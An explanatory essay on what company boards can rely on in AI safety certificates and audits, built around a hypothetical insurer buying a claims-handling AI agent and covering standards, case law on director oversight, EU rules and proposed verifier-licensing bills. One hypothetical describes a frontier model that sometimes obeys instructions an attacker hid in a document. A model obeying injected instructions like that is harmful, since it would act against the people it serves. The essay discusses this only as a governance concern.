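# Whether AI safety certification can be delegated, and what a board can verify about a certificate

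## What an AI safety certificate says and who stands behind it

An AI safety certificate is a statement by an outside body that an AI system, or the organisation that makes or runs it, met a named standard at a named time. Companies that buy AI products use certificates as evidence that someone competent has examined the product, usually because they cannot examine it themselves. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* attributes this to AI developers rarely letting outsiders check whether their software is reliable, secure and free of harmful bias. The other obstacle is a lack of skill, and the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes outside assessors as a service to firms that lack the ability in-house. It counted 524 companies in the UK in 2024 selling AI assurance, the testing and auditing meant to give people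 justified confidence in a system. Independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of that market.

A board that accepts an AI safety certificate delegates part of its judgement to a body it did not choose and usually cannot question. How much it can sensibly delegate depends on what the signer claimed, what the claim covers, and on whose authority the signer made it.

### The insurer and its papers

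The running example is an invented mid-sized home and car insurer that buys an AI agent to handle claims. An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. This one reads claim forms and photographs, compares them with the policy, pays small claims on its own, and sends larger ones to a human handler with a recommendation.

The vendor is the company that sells the agent. It pays another company, the developer, to use the AI model inside the agent, which the developer trained. This is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available. The insurer is the deployer, meaning it uses the system in its own work and answers for the results. An assessor is any outside body that tests, audits or certifies one of these companies or its system.

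Before the board approves the purchase, its members might see some or all of these documents:

- a certificate that the vendor conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI;
- a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls over its information systems;
- an AIUC-1 certificate for the claims agent;
- an outside evaluation of the frontier model or, more probably, the developer's summary of one;
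- the vendor's own answers to the insurer's questionnaire.

The board paper may summarise all this in one line saying that the product is "independently certified". Boards and salespeople use "certificate" loosely for most of these documents, and here the word also covers favourable audit reports. But different parties sign the documents, and only one document is mainly about the product the insurer is buying.

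### Evaluation, audit, attestation, certification and accreditation

Most of the formal vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC. Their joint standard *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines terms for checking any product, process, person or organisation.

*Evaluation* is the loosest of the five words. In AI it generally means running a system on chosen tasks and recording what it does. The nearest ISO/IEC term is testing, which means determining a characteristic of something according to a procedure. An evaluator who signs a report asserts that the model behaved in a particular way under specified conditions, over a specified number of trials. The evaluator may leave open whether that result is good enough.

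In an *audit*, the auditor gathers information about something, judges objectively how far it meets a list of requirements, and signs for those findings. The requirements are set before the audit begins, so an auditor may notice a danger that isn't on the list and have no obvious place to record it.

*Attestation* happens after the evidence has been gathered. Someone reviews the evidence, decides that it shows the requirements are met, and issues a statement saying so. A vendor can attest to its own product, in which case ISO/IEC calls the statement a declaration. Accountants use "attestation" more narrowly, for work that ends in an accountant's signed report on another party's claims or controls. So "attested" on a vendor's website could refer to an accountant's opinion or to a statement by the vendor itself.

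*Certification* is attestation by a third party, and the certification body signs it. ISO/IEC requires that body to be independent of the provider and have no interest in using the thing being assessed. An outside consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control is performing a first-party activity. An outside firm that inspects a supplier on a buyer's behalf is performing a second-party one.

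*Accreditation* is a signed statement by an accreditation body that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. The statement does not cover the vendor or the agent, and the accreditation body has normally examined neither.

### Procedures or behaviour

The most useful way to sort the documents in the insurer's file is by subject. Some cover how an organisation runs itself, and others cover what a system did when somebody tested it.

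ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's procedures. It is a standard for an "AI management system", which *Information technology* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025), the rulebook for bodies that certify against the standard, defines as the elements an organisation uses to set policies, objectives and processes for providing, developing or using AI. A-LIGN's *Third-Party Risk Management Under ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act*, written by a firm that sells these audits, lists what the standard requires: defined processes, assigned responsibilities, operational controls, monitoring, corrective action and evidence. An auditor working to it would check whether the vendor has a way to find and correct wrong payments, but the certificate does not cover how many wrong payments the agent makes.

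The certificate also does not make the agent a certified product. ISO/IEC treats product certification as a separate scheme with its own rules for putting a mark on the product, though a management-system certificate can contribute to it. Because the standard is open to any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI, the developer, the vendor and the insurer could each hold a certificate. Each would cover a different set of procedures, so a board would need to check the name on the certificate to know which it had.

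A SOC 2 report also deals mainly with procedures. Licensed accountants examine a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, as Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. Typical controls cover who may log in and how staff approve software changes. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' body that owns the criteria, published a draft that adds points on AI governance, model monitoring, data poisoning and prompt manipulation (text written to make a model misbehave). If the AICPA adopts the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, with early adoption allowed. A SOC 2 report in the insurer's file at the end of 2026 predates any new criteria.

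AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup. It has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that agents need a separate standard because a static model's mistake can wait for the next round of training, whereas an agent's wrong action may already have set off a chain of others in connected systems, such as payments from the insurer's account.

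The security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor picks an auditor, the auditor collects evidence and writes the report, and AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. He advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains, because they contain controls that call for judgement and that a vendor can satisfy with documentation alone. A director who saw the word "safety" on the certificate would probably assume that those controls had been tested.

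Companies are adopting the certificate even so. KPMG obtained one for one of its own AI systems, and it names the coding tool Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey among the other holders. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the accountants' institute had partnered with AIUC. Their joint offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, so a buyer may soon receive an opinion on the vendor's controls together with a certificate for the vendor's AI agent.

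Evaluations of frontier models have the least settled form. They test what a model can do and whether the developer's safeguards hold up under attack. In a White House accord of 29 September 2026, large AI companies committed to bringing in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who qualifies to do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the objection concerns the accord's wording and does not depend on who raises it. Building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure is also "notoriously difficult", according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the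 Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group.

| Document | Signer | Procedures or behaviour? | What the signer asserts | Who vouches for the signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | An organisation's procedures | The organisation's AI management system fulfils the standard | An accreditation body, if the certifier has accreditation |
| SOC 2 report | Licensed accountant | An organisation's procedures | An opinion on whether the described controls exist and work | The accountant's licence and the AICPA's standards |
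| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC, drawing on an auditor's report and its own tests | Both: the agent's behaviour under test and the vendor's controls | The agent in scope met AIUC-1 | AIUC itself, which accredits the auditors |
| Frontier-model evaluation | Outside evaluator | The model's behaviour | Results under stated test conditions | No settled body |

None of these signers asserts that the agent will handle this insurer's claims safely. Sales material can give a different impression. On its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI, a large certification company, promises to help demonstrate that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real-world use in companies. The buyer still has to judge whether an agent is good enough for its own company and task.

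"Accredited" means different things in the table's last column, so a board has to ask who did the accrediting. Sensiba, an American audit firm, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by ANAB, a US accreditation body that first granted an accreditation for that standard in September 2024. Sensiba also holds provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor from AIUC. ANAB is a separate body that can judge the certifier against published rules; ISO (2025) lists accreditation bodies among the intended users of ISO/IEC 42006. AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and also decides who may audit. AIUC's use of the word is still correct, because ISO/IEC accepts that an accreditor's authority may come from government, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of a scheme.

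Even the organisation at the top of this hierarchy can change. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), for years the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, shut down on 1 January 2026. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) is still available on an archived website that directs readers to a new organisation, the Global Accreditation Cooperation.

### Who has a contract with whom

In principle, the parties form a chain: accreditor, assessor, developer, vendor, deployer, board. The contracts do not quite follow this chain because the developer and the vendor each deal with their own assessors. In the insurer's case, the contracts would usually look like this.

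| Parties | Contract? | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditor and assessor | Yes | Checks on the assessor's competence and impartiality |
| Developer and its assessor | Yes | Tests of the model, on terms the two agree |
| Vendor and its assessors | Yes | Audit of the vendor and tests of the agent, within an agreed scope |
| Developer and vendor | Yes | Use of the model |
| Vendor and insurer | Yes | Supply of the agent, and whatever papers the vendor promises |
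| Insurer and developer | Usually none | |
| Insurer and any of the assessors | Usually none | |

The insurer's board does not appear in the table because it is part of the insurer. It learns about the agent mostly from the managers who report to it. The insurer's only relevant contract is with the vendor, so it must ask the vendor to obtain anything it wants from the developer or an assessor. Real chains can be longer. A-LIGN points out that most AI systems combine somebody else's model with outside datasets, cloud hosting and monitoring services, and each of those suppliers may have its own certificates.

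Evaluation findings lose detail as they pass from the evaluator to the board. Suppose an evaluator finds that the frontier model, in a small share of trials, obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. The evaluator reports this to the developer, which publishes a summary giving only the overall score. The vendor quotes the score in its sales file, and the insurer's purchasing staff note that the model "passed independent evaluation". The insurer uses the agent to process strangers' documents, so this is the one finding that bears directly on its business. Nobody has lied, but the developer's summary left the finding out, and it never reaches the board.

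### The developer's board and the deployer's board

Much of the current discussion of boards and AI assessors concerns the developer's board. Under the White House accord, as Desai describes it, a developer's internal teams handle the risks that assessors identify, and an independent committee of the board oversees the findings and the response. These directors can usually meet the assessor in person. Their company commissioned the work and can open its files, so they can ask what the assessor left out, which findings the managers disputed, and whether another month of testing would have changed the result. The vendor's directors are in much the same position with the firm that audits the vendor.

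The insurer's directors usually have only the document. The assessor doesn't have to meet them, and its duty of confidentiality to its client may prevent it from answering their letters. A large customer can sometimes get a call with the assessor written into the purchase contract, and any deployer can hire its own assessor, but a mid-sized insurer buying a standard product will often do neither. Advice on "overseeing the assessor" makes sense for a developer's board but gives the insurer's board very little to act on, even though the insurer must answer to the policyholder whose claim went wrong.

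### Three kinds of distance

An assessor is most plainly distant from the people who rely on its work when it has no contract with them. The vendor or developer agreed the questions and received the full answers, but the insurer cannot require the assessor to explain a phrase or look again. A statement of conformity does little to change this, since the assurance it conveys, according to ISO/IEC, "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

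An assessor can also evaluate a system without seeing the setting where it will be used. CDT notes how hard it is to foresee the ways people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings. The frontier model's evaluator may have finished before the vendor started building the claims agent. The AIUC-1 tests are closer to the insurer's use, but the vendor chooses which agent to submit and with which tools and data, and that version may not have been connected to a payment system like the insurer's. ISO/IEC distinguishes *verification*, which confirms claims about things that have already happened, such as test results, from *validation*, which confirms that a claim about a specific future use is plausible. The board is deciding about a future use, but most of the documents it has are verifications of past events.

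A certificate can also become outdated. Since the assessment, the vendor may have changed its instructions to the model, or the developer may have replaced the model. Certification bodies therefore repeat some of their checks (called surveillance in the ISO/IEC vocabulary) and can suspend or withdraw a certificate, but the copy in the insurer's file won't show that they have withdrawn it.

These distances vary independently. The developer's directors avoid only the first, because they can summon their evaluator. The evaluator can't tell them about claims handling, having never seen any. An assessor hired by the insurer would have a contract with the right party and could test the agent this month on the insurer's own old claims. But that assessor would probably have to work without access to the agent's code, which the vendor holds, or the model, which the developer holds.

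## Which duties a board can hand over and which it keeps

When the insurer's directors approve the claims agent based on the vendor's certificates, they may feel they have passed the safety question to someone better qualified. This could mean four things, and the law treats each differently.

### Four senses of handing over

- *Delegating a task* means getting someone else to do a piece of work, such as running the claims agent on a few thousand old claims and counting its mistakes.
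- *Relying on advice* means making a decision on the basis of somebody else's opinion. The directors still decide, but the law may excuse them if the opinion was wrong.
- *Transferring liability* means arranging for someone else to bear the legal cost of a failure, usually through insurance or an indemnity (a promise in a contract to make good the other side's losses).
- *Transferring accountability* would mean that somebody else has to answer for the result to courts, regulators, shareholders and the policyholder whose claim went wrong.

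No law requires directors to test software themselves, and the law lets them rely on advice, subject to conditions. But delegating a task does not transfer all the liability for it. Even if a vendor has promised to indemnify an insurer, a policyholder can still sue the insurer and win. The insurer must then recover the money from the vendor, which may no longer have it.

A board can hand over almost none of its accountability. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he brought a complaint, a Canadian small-claims tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800.

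Erpenbach writes in *Board Oversight of AI*, an article on the University of Oxford's law blog, that a company remains responsible for a decision it delegates, however carefully it documents the delegation. Good paperwork, such as a vendor's certificate in the insurer's file, is evidence that the company was diligent.

### Relying on an expert whom somebody else chose

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law governs their directors' duties. Section 141(e) of the state's General Corporation Law says that directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers and board committees. The same protection covers good-faith reliance on outside experts, if the directors reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's professional competence and the expert was "selected with reasonable care by or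 on behalf of the corporation".

The vendor's certificate fits this badly, because the vendor selected the assessor. The insurer's directors could argue that their own staff adopted the assessor by checking its credentials before accepting the certificate, but it is doubtful that this counts as selection. They would have a stronger argument if the insurer's chief risk officer studied the certificate, compared it with the planned use, and wrote a report for the board, because they would then be relying on one of the insurer's own officers, whom the statute expressly covers.

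A director who relies on a SOC 2 report as evidence that an AI model can tell hail damage from old dents may not meet the condition about competence, because the accountant who signed the report may know nothing about how to judge that.

Even where both conditions hold, a shareholder can defeat the protection. The Delaware Supreme Court listed several ways in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a severance payment at Disney. One is to show that the directors did not rely on the expert, which would be easy if they had seen only the words "independently certified". Another is to show that the problem was so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert had advised.

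Section 141(e) is most useful for a one-time decision, such as approving the purchase. Directors also have a duty to monitor the company afterwards, and they tried pointing to outside inspectors to show they had met it.

### Why outside inspection did not count as board oversight

The duty takes its name from Caremark International, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement of the resulting claims against its directors. The court said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to them. Under later decisions, directors can fail in this duty either by having no such system or by having one and ignoring its warnings.

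Shareholders seldom win these cases because they have to show bad faith, and carelessness isn't enough. An article on the legal news site Mondaq (2021) quotes a judge who called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" for a plaintiff.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception, at least at the motion to dismiss. A shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texan ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak in 2015 in which three people died. The lower court dismissed the case because, according to an article on JD Supra, the board did receive reports from managers and outsiders about the company's operations. The directors also argued that they did not need to monitor food safety at board level, since the company had to follow extensive federal and state rules and government inspectors regularly visited its factories. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme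 Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports Delaware's Supreme Court's answer that nominal compliance with the regulations did not imply that the board had "implemented a system to monitor food safety at the board level".

The complaint alleged that Blue Bell's board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report bad results. It also alleged that managers knew about problems inspectors had reported over several years and about listeria found in the company's own tests, but that the board's minutes showed no sign of either. So the outside inspections had produced useful information, but the company had no dependable way of getting it to the directors, and another inspection would have informed only the managers.

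The same argument arose two years later over Boeing's 737 MAX, which had crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had certified the model as fit to fly. The Delaware judge Morgan Zurn (2021), in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed shareholders to pursue claims against the directors on both grounds: that they had no reporting system for airplane safety and that they had ignored a warning.

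From 2011 until August 2019, Boeing's board had five standing committees. None was specifically responsible for overseeing airplane safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. A former director said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Several airlines, including Southwest and Delta, did have board-level arrangements for safety. Following *Marchand*, the court held that satisfying a product's regulator did not prove that the board had done its own job.

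The shareholders' complaint also gave a reason to doubt how far the board could rely on the regulator's approval. Boeing had not explained the new software adequately to pilots or regulators. Accident investigators had already found in 2014 that Boeing made misleading and unfounded claims to the FAA about the batteries in another aircraft, the 787. A regulator that gets much of its information from the company can't easily warn the directors about something the company has kept from both. The firm that audits the claims agent's vendor depends on the vendor for information in much the same way.

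Both rulings came early in the case, when the judge takes the complaint's factual claims as true and decides only whether the lawsuit may continue. The case against Boeing's directors settled before trial. The settlement paid the company $237.5 million and required changes to its board. The money went to the company because shareholders bring such claims on its behalf. The families of the dead had to sue separately, as an insurer's policyholders would.

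A second Boeing case shows what a board gains by setting up the missing system. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) dismissed their claims in August. By then the board had a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Under a standing procedure, directors were to be told about serious incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. They also received regular updates on defects at Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier that made about 70% of each 737 MAX, and on management's response.

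The panel still blew off. The judge noted that much of the reporting had nothing to do with the causes of the accident, and directors are not liable merely because a general risk came about. A board can therefore do everything Delaware law requires of it with a reporting system that misses the fault that causes an accident. That should reassure the insurer's directors about being sued, but it gives them less assurance that the agent is safe.

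These cases may not apply to the insurer. They concern risks at the heart of a company's business, and paying claims is close to the heart of an insurer's. But a run of wrong payments is much less serious than two plane crashes, and most errors by the agent would never cause the kind of damage that leads to one of these lawsuits. The more practical lesson is that the certificate, like the FDA inspection or the FAA approval, cannot replace a manager whose job is to tell the board, on fixed dates and between them if necessary, how often the agent has paid the wrong amount.

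### Supervising a delegate and reading what one signs

English and Australian courts have been more specific about what directors must do after delegating. Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million in concealed trades. Leeson controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it. The government applied to disqualify several former Barings directors from running companies, and the High Court disqualified them in *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999).

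The judge, Jonathan Parker, set out principles that courts still cite. Directors must acquire and maintain enough knowledge of the business to do their jobs. They may delegate functions to people below them and trust those people to a reasonable extent, but they still have a duty to supervise. How much supervision is enough depends on the facts, including the director's role in the company.

Leeson had been reporting large profits from trading that was supposed to carry almost no risk, and nobody needed to understand derivatives in depth to wonder how. Similarly, if the claims agent halved the insurer's costs in its first month, a director could reasonably ask whether it was settling valid claims faster or rejecting more of them, and a certificate issued before the agent went live would not contain the answer.

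In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission sued the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, for approving accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on their managers and the outside auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, and neither had pointed out the mistake. Justice John Middleton of the Federal Court held that the directors had breached their duties. Each of them had to read the accounts, understand them and compare them with what they already knew, including that large debts would soon fall due. The judge did not accept the length and complexity of the directors' papers as an excuse, because a board can control how much information it receives and in what form.

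The parallel with a certificate is not exact, because Australian law makes directors responsible for approving the accounts and no general rule requires them to approve a software certificate. Middleton also accepted that directors can rely on specialists for much of their work. But they could not leave to others a document that was theirs to approve when anyone reading it with ordinary care would have seen the error.

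A director could apply that standard to the insurer's file without technical training, and would notice that the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gave no error rate for the claims agent. But to find out whether the agent resists hidden instructions, the director would have to rely on a specialist, and would again face the Delaware question about who chose the specialist.

### What EU financial rules leave with the firm

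Regulators of financial firms have put much of this in writing. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, most insurers and many other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers the risks of information and communication technology, including technology that a firm buys from others. Article 5 gives a firm's management body ultimate responsibility for managing those risks. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations under DORA and financial services law.

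An EU insurer would almost certainly have to treat a vendor-hosted claims agent as one of these services. If the agent supports a "critical or important function", as claims handling probably is, the contract must give the insurer rights to access, inspect and audit the vendor. These rights fill part of the gap in the chain of contracts. The insurer still has no rights against the vendor's assessor, but it can audit the vendor directly or appoint its own assessor to do so.

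Older rules on outsourcing follow the same principle. Article 49 of Solvency II, the main EU law on insurers, keeps an insurer fully responsible for its obligations when it outsources any of its activities. Under the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines, a bank's management body cannot delegate its responsibilities through outsourcing. The bank may use a supplier's certificates and audit reports as part of its checks. For critical or important functions, however, it has to judge whether they are adequate for its own regulatory duties, and it should not rely on them alone over time. DORA's detailed rules on contracts are similar.

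American insurance regulators have reached much the same result with less binding measures. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, which states can issue as their own. States that issue it remind insurers that decisions they make with AI must comply with insurance law, and expect them to investigate systems they buy from others.

A financial regulator will generally accept a certificate as evidence that an insurer took care in choosing a vendor. If the AI agent wrongly refuses claims, the regulator will still hold the insurer responsible.

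### What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for deployers, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the "provider", which in the running example would be the vendor of the claims agent.

Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system has to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
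- make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls it;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a serious kind of risk;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

For many listed uses, the deployer must also tell people when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them. Breaching these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A certificate for the system does not fulfil any of these duties, because they concern what happens inside the deployer's own business. However, the Act lets financial firms meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

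These rules probably don't apply to the claims agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not handling home and car claims. If the insurer later used the agent to help price life cover, it would be using a high-risk system. If the vendor had not intended that use, the Act could treat the insurer as the provider, which has much heavier duties.

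A board might also assume that every high-risk system has been through an outside examination. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and insurance pricing, the provider carries out the assessment itself and signs a declaration that the system conforms. The system can then carry the CE mark without any outside body having looked at it. Two groups are different:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
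|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, and life and health insurance pricing | The provider |
| Listed biometric uses, such as remote identification of people | The provider or an outside body, at the provider's choice, if the provider fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself one, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires, which is often an outside body |

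When the Act became law in 2024, the duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An insurer buying a system at the end of 2026 may therefore hear a vendor describe it as "AI Act compliant" a year before the relevant duties begin.

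### Suing the assessor

If the board stays accountable, it might still hope to recover some of its losses from an assessor that did poor work. Without a contract, the insurer would have to show that the assessor owed it a duty of care. Courts have long been wary of finding such a duty. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditor did not owe a duty to investors who used the audited accounts to decide whether to buy its shares. The judges did not want the auditor to be liable to anyone who happened to read the accounts.

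The fullest test of whether people outside the contract can recover damages from a certifier involved breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system. It did so as a *notified body*, an assessor that an EU government designates to check products under EU law. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants.

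PIP became insolvent, so many of the women sought compensation from the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

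In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job properly. The court accepted that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but held that national law determines whether a patient can claim damages from one that failed in its duties.

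Schmitt lost when the case returned to Germany, because TÜV Rheinland had received no warning sign that would have obliged it to investigate further. National courts have since reached different conclusions. In a 2020 claim by a health insurer, the German court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the implants were taken off the market.

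The insurer would be in a weaker position than the patients were. The patients had suffered physical injury, while the insurer would mostly be claiming for lost money, which courts are slower to award without a contract. TÜV Rheinland also had a role under a law meant partly to protect patients, whereas the assessors in the insurer's file have no such role because the vendor obtained its certificates voluntarily. The EU ruling does suggest a modest step the insurer can take, which is to send the certifier any evidence it finds that the agent no longer meets the standard. The certifier would then find it harder to explain why it did nothing.

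EU law on medical devices has since become stricter and now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits. Legislators added this duty after the courts had declined to read it into the old rules.

### The case for licensed verifiers

In all these examples, the law treats an outside assessment as evidence at most. Several American schemes would give it more formal weight by having government license or approve the assessors. The bills usually call such an assessor an independent verification organization (IVO); "licensed verifier" is a plainer term.

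The idea owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out their case before criticising it. In Hadfield's "regulatory markets", the government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it, and AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. Ball compares the arrangement to bank supervision and calls the version he favours "private governance". Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned that version into model legislation.

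Supporters of private verification argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that train them, and that a detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect. Private verifiers can hire people who know the technology and change their methods without waiting for a new law. If several compete, better ways of testing ought to spread. Fathom adds that government would keep the most important powers, because it would set one public standard for all verifiers and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable in practice.

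The case for delegating certification is strongest where harm is frequent and easy to count. If verifiers certified claims agents, a regulator could compare their customers' error rates after a year and remove the worst verifier. The bills mostly concern catastrophes, where this would work much less well, because careless and careful verifiers alike might go ten years without a disaster. The regulator would then have to judge them on their methods. That takes expertise, and government's supposed lack of it was a reason to delegate. Critics also object that developers would pick and pay their own verifiers.

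### What the schemes would change

The most ambitious scheme is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows it pending in committee since 23 July. The bill would require developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both measured over three years, to hire an outside auditor annually to check whether they had followed their own published safety frameworks. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks and controls were good enough.

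The verifier would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time so the developer could not edit them first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommendations and 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

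The bill would have a verifier certify that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the bill's test for whether the model's risks are acceptably controlled. An engineer can estimate how likely an attack is, but deciding what benefits would justify a given chance of mass death is a political judgement. The bill would leave much of that judgement to a private firm working under government rules.

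The verifier would also be almost impossible to sue. If a catastrophic risk came about in a model it had assessed, it would be immune from all claims except those for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The developer would not share this immunity. Victims would have to prove the verifier's misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had complied with the regulations could not be guilty of it. The women who sued TÜV Rheinland would have failed under such a rule. Supporters could fairly reply that few firms would take on this work if one disaster could bankrupt them. But verifiers would then have little reason to be careful beyond the threat of losing their licence.

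The FRONTIER Act would change little for the insurer. It puts no duty on a company that only deploys a model, and it leaves states free to regulate how deployers use AI. The insurer's staff could read the published reports on the frontier model inside the agent, which would be better than a developer's own summary. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so a verifier could give a model a clean report without considering whether it misreads repair invoices.

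California has chosen a voluntary scheme. The Institute for Law & AI describes an earlier version of SB 813 that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. The version that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 has no such shield. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers. Nobody has to hire a verifier, and the state does not endorse any system that verifiers assess.

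Under the final sentence, when someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This applies to defendants that use AI as well as those that develop it, so the insurer could cite an audit in its own defence. The person suing could answer that the auditor had examined a different version, or had never looked at claims. A judge or jury would then have to decide how much weight to give the audit.

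Connecticut's scheme is narrower and more experimental. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), a state department will run a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 with no more than five verifiers. Each applicant proposes the risks it will check, the level of risk it considers acceptable, and how it will measure the results. A verifier must reassess a model after a material change to its training data, intended use or deployment setting.

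A company can use a Connecticut verification in court only when a private party sues for personal injury or property damage and the harm falls within the verifier's approved scope. The verification is inadmissible in a case brought by the attorney general or a state agency. A company also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. A policyholder whose claim the agent wrongly refused has mainly lost money, which a court might not regard as property damage. If the state's insurance regulator took up the complaint, the company couldn't use the verification either.

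Other states are working on the supply of assessors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois now requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, while Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system. California has also passed a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. AB 1405 could affect the insurer directly, since a deployer that wanted its own assessment in California would have to hire a registered firm.

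### The White House accord

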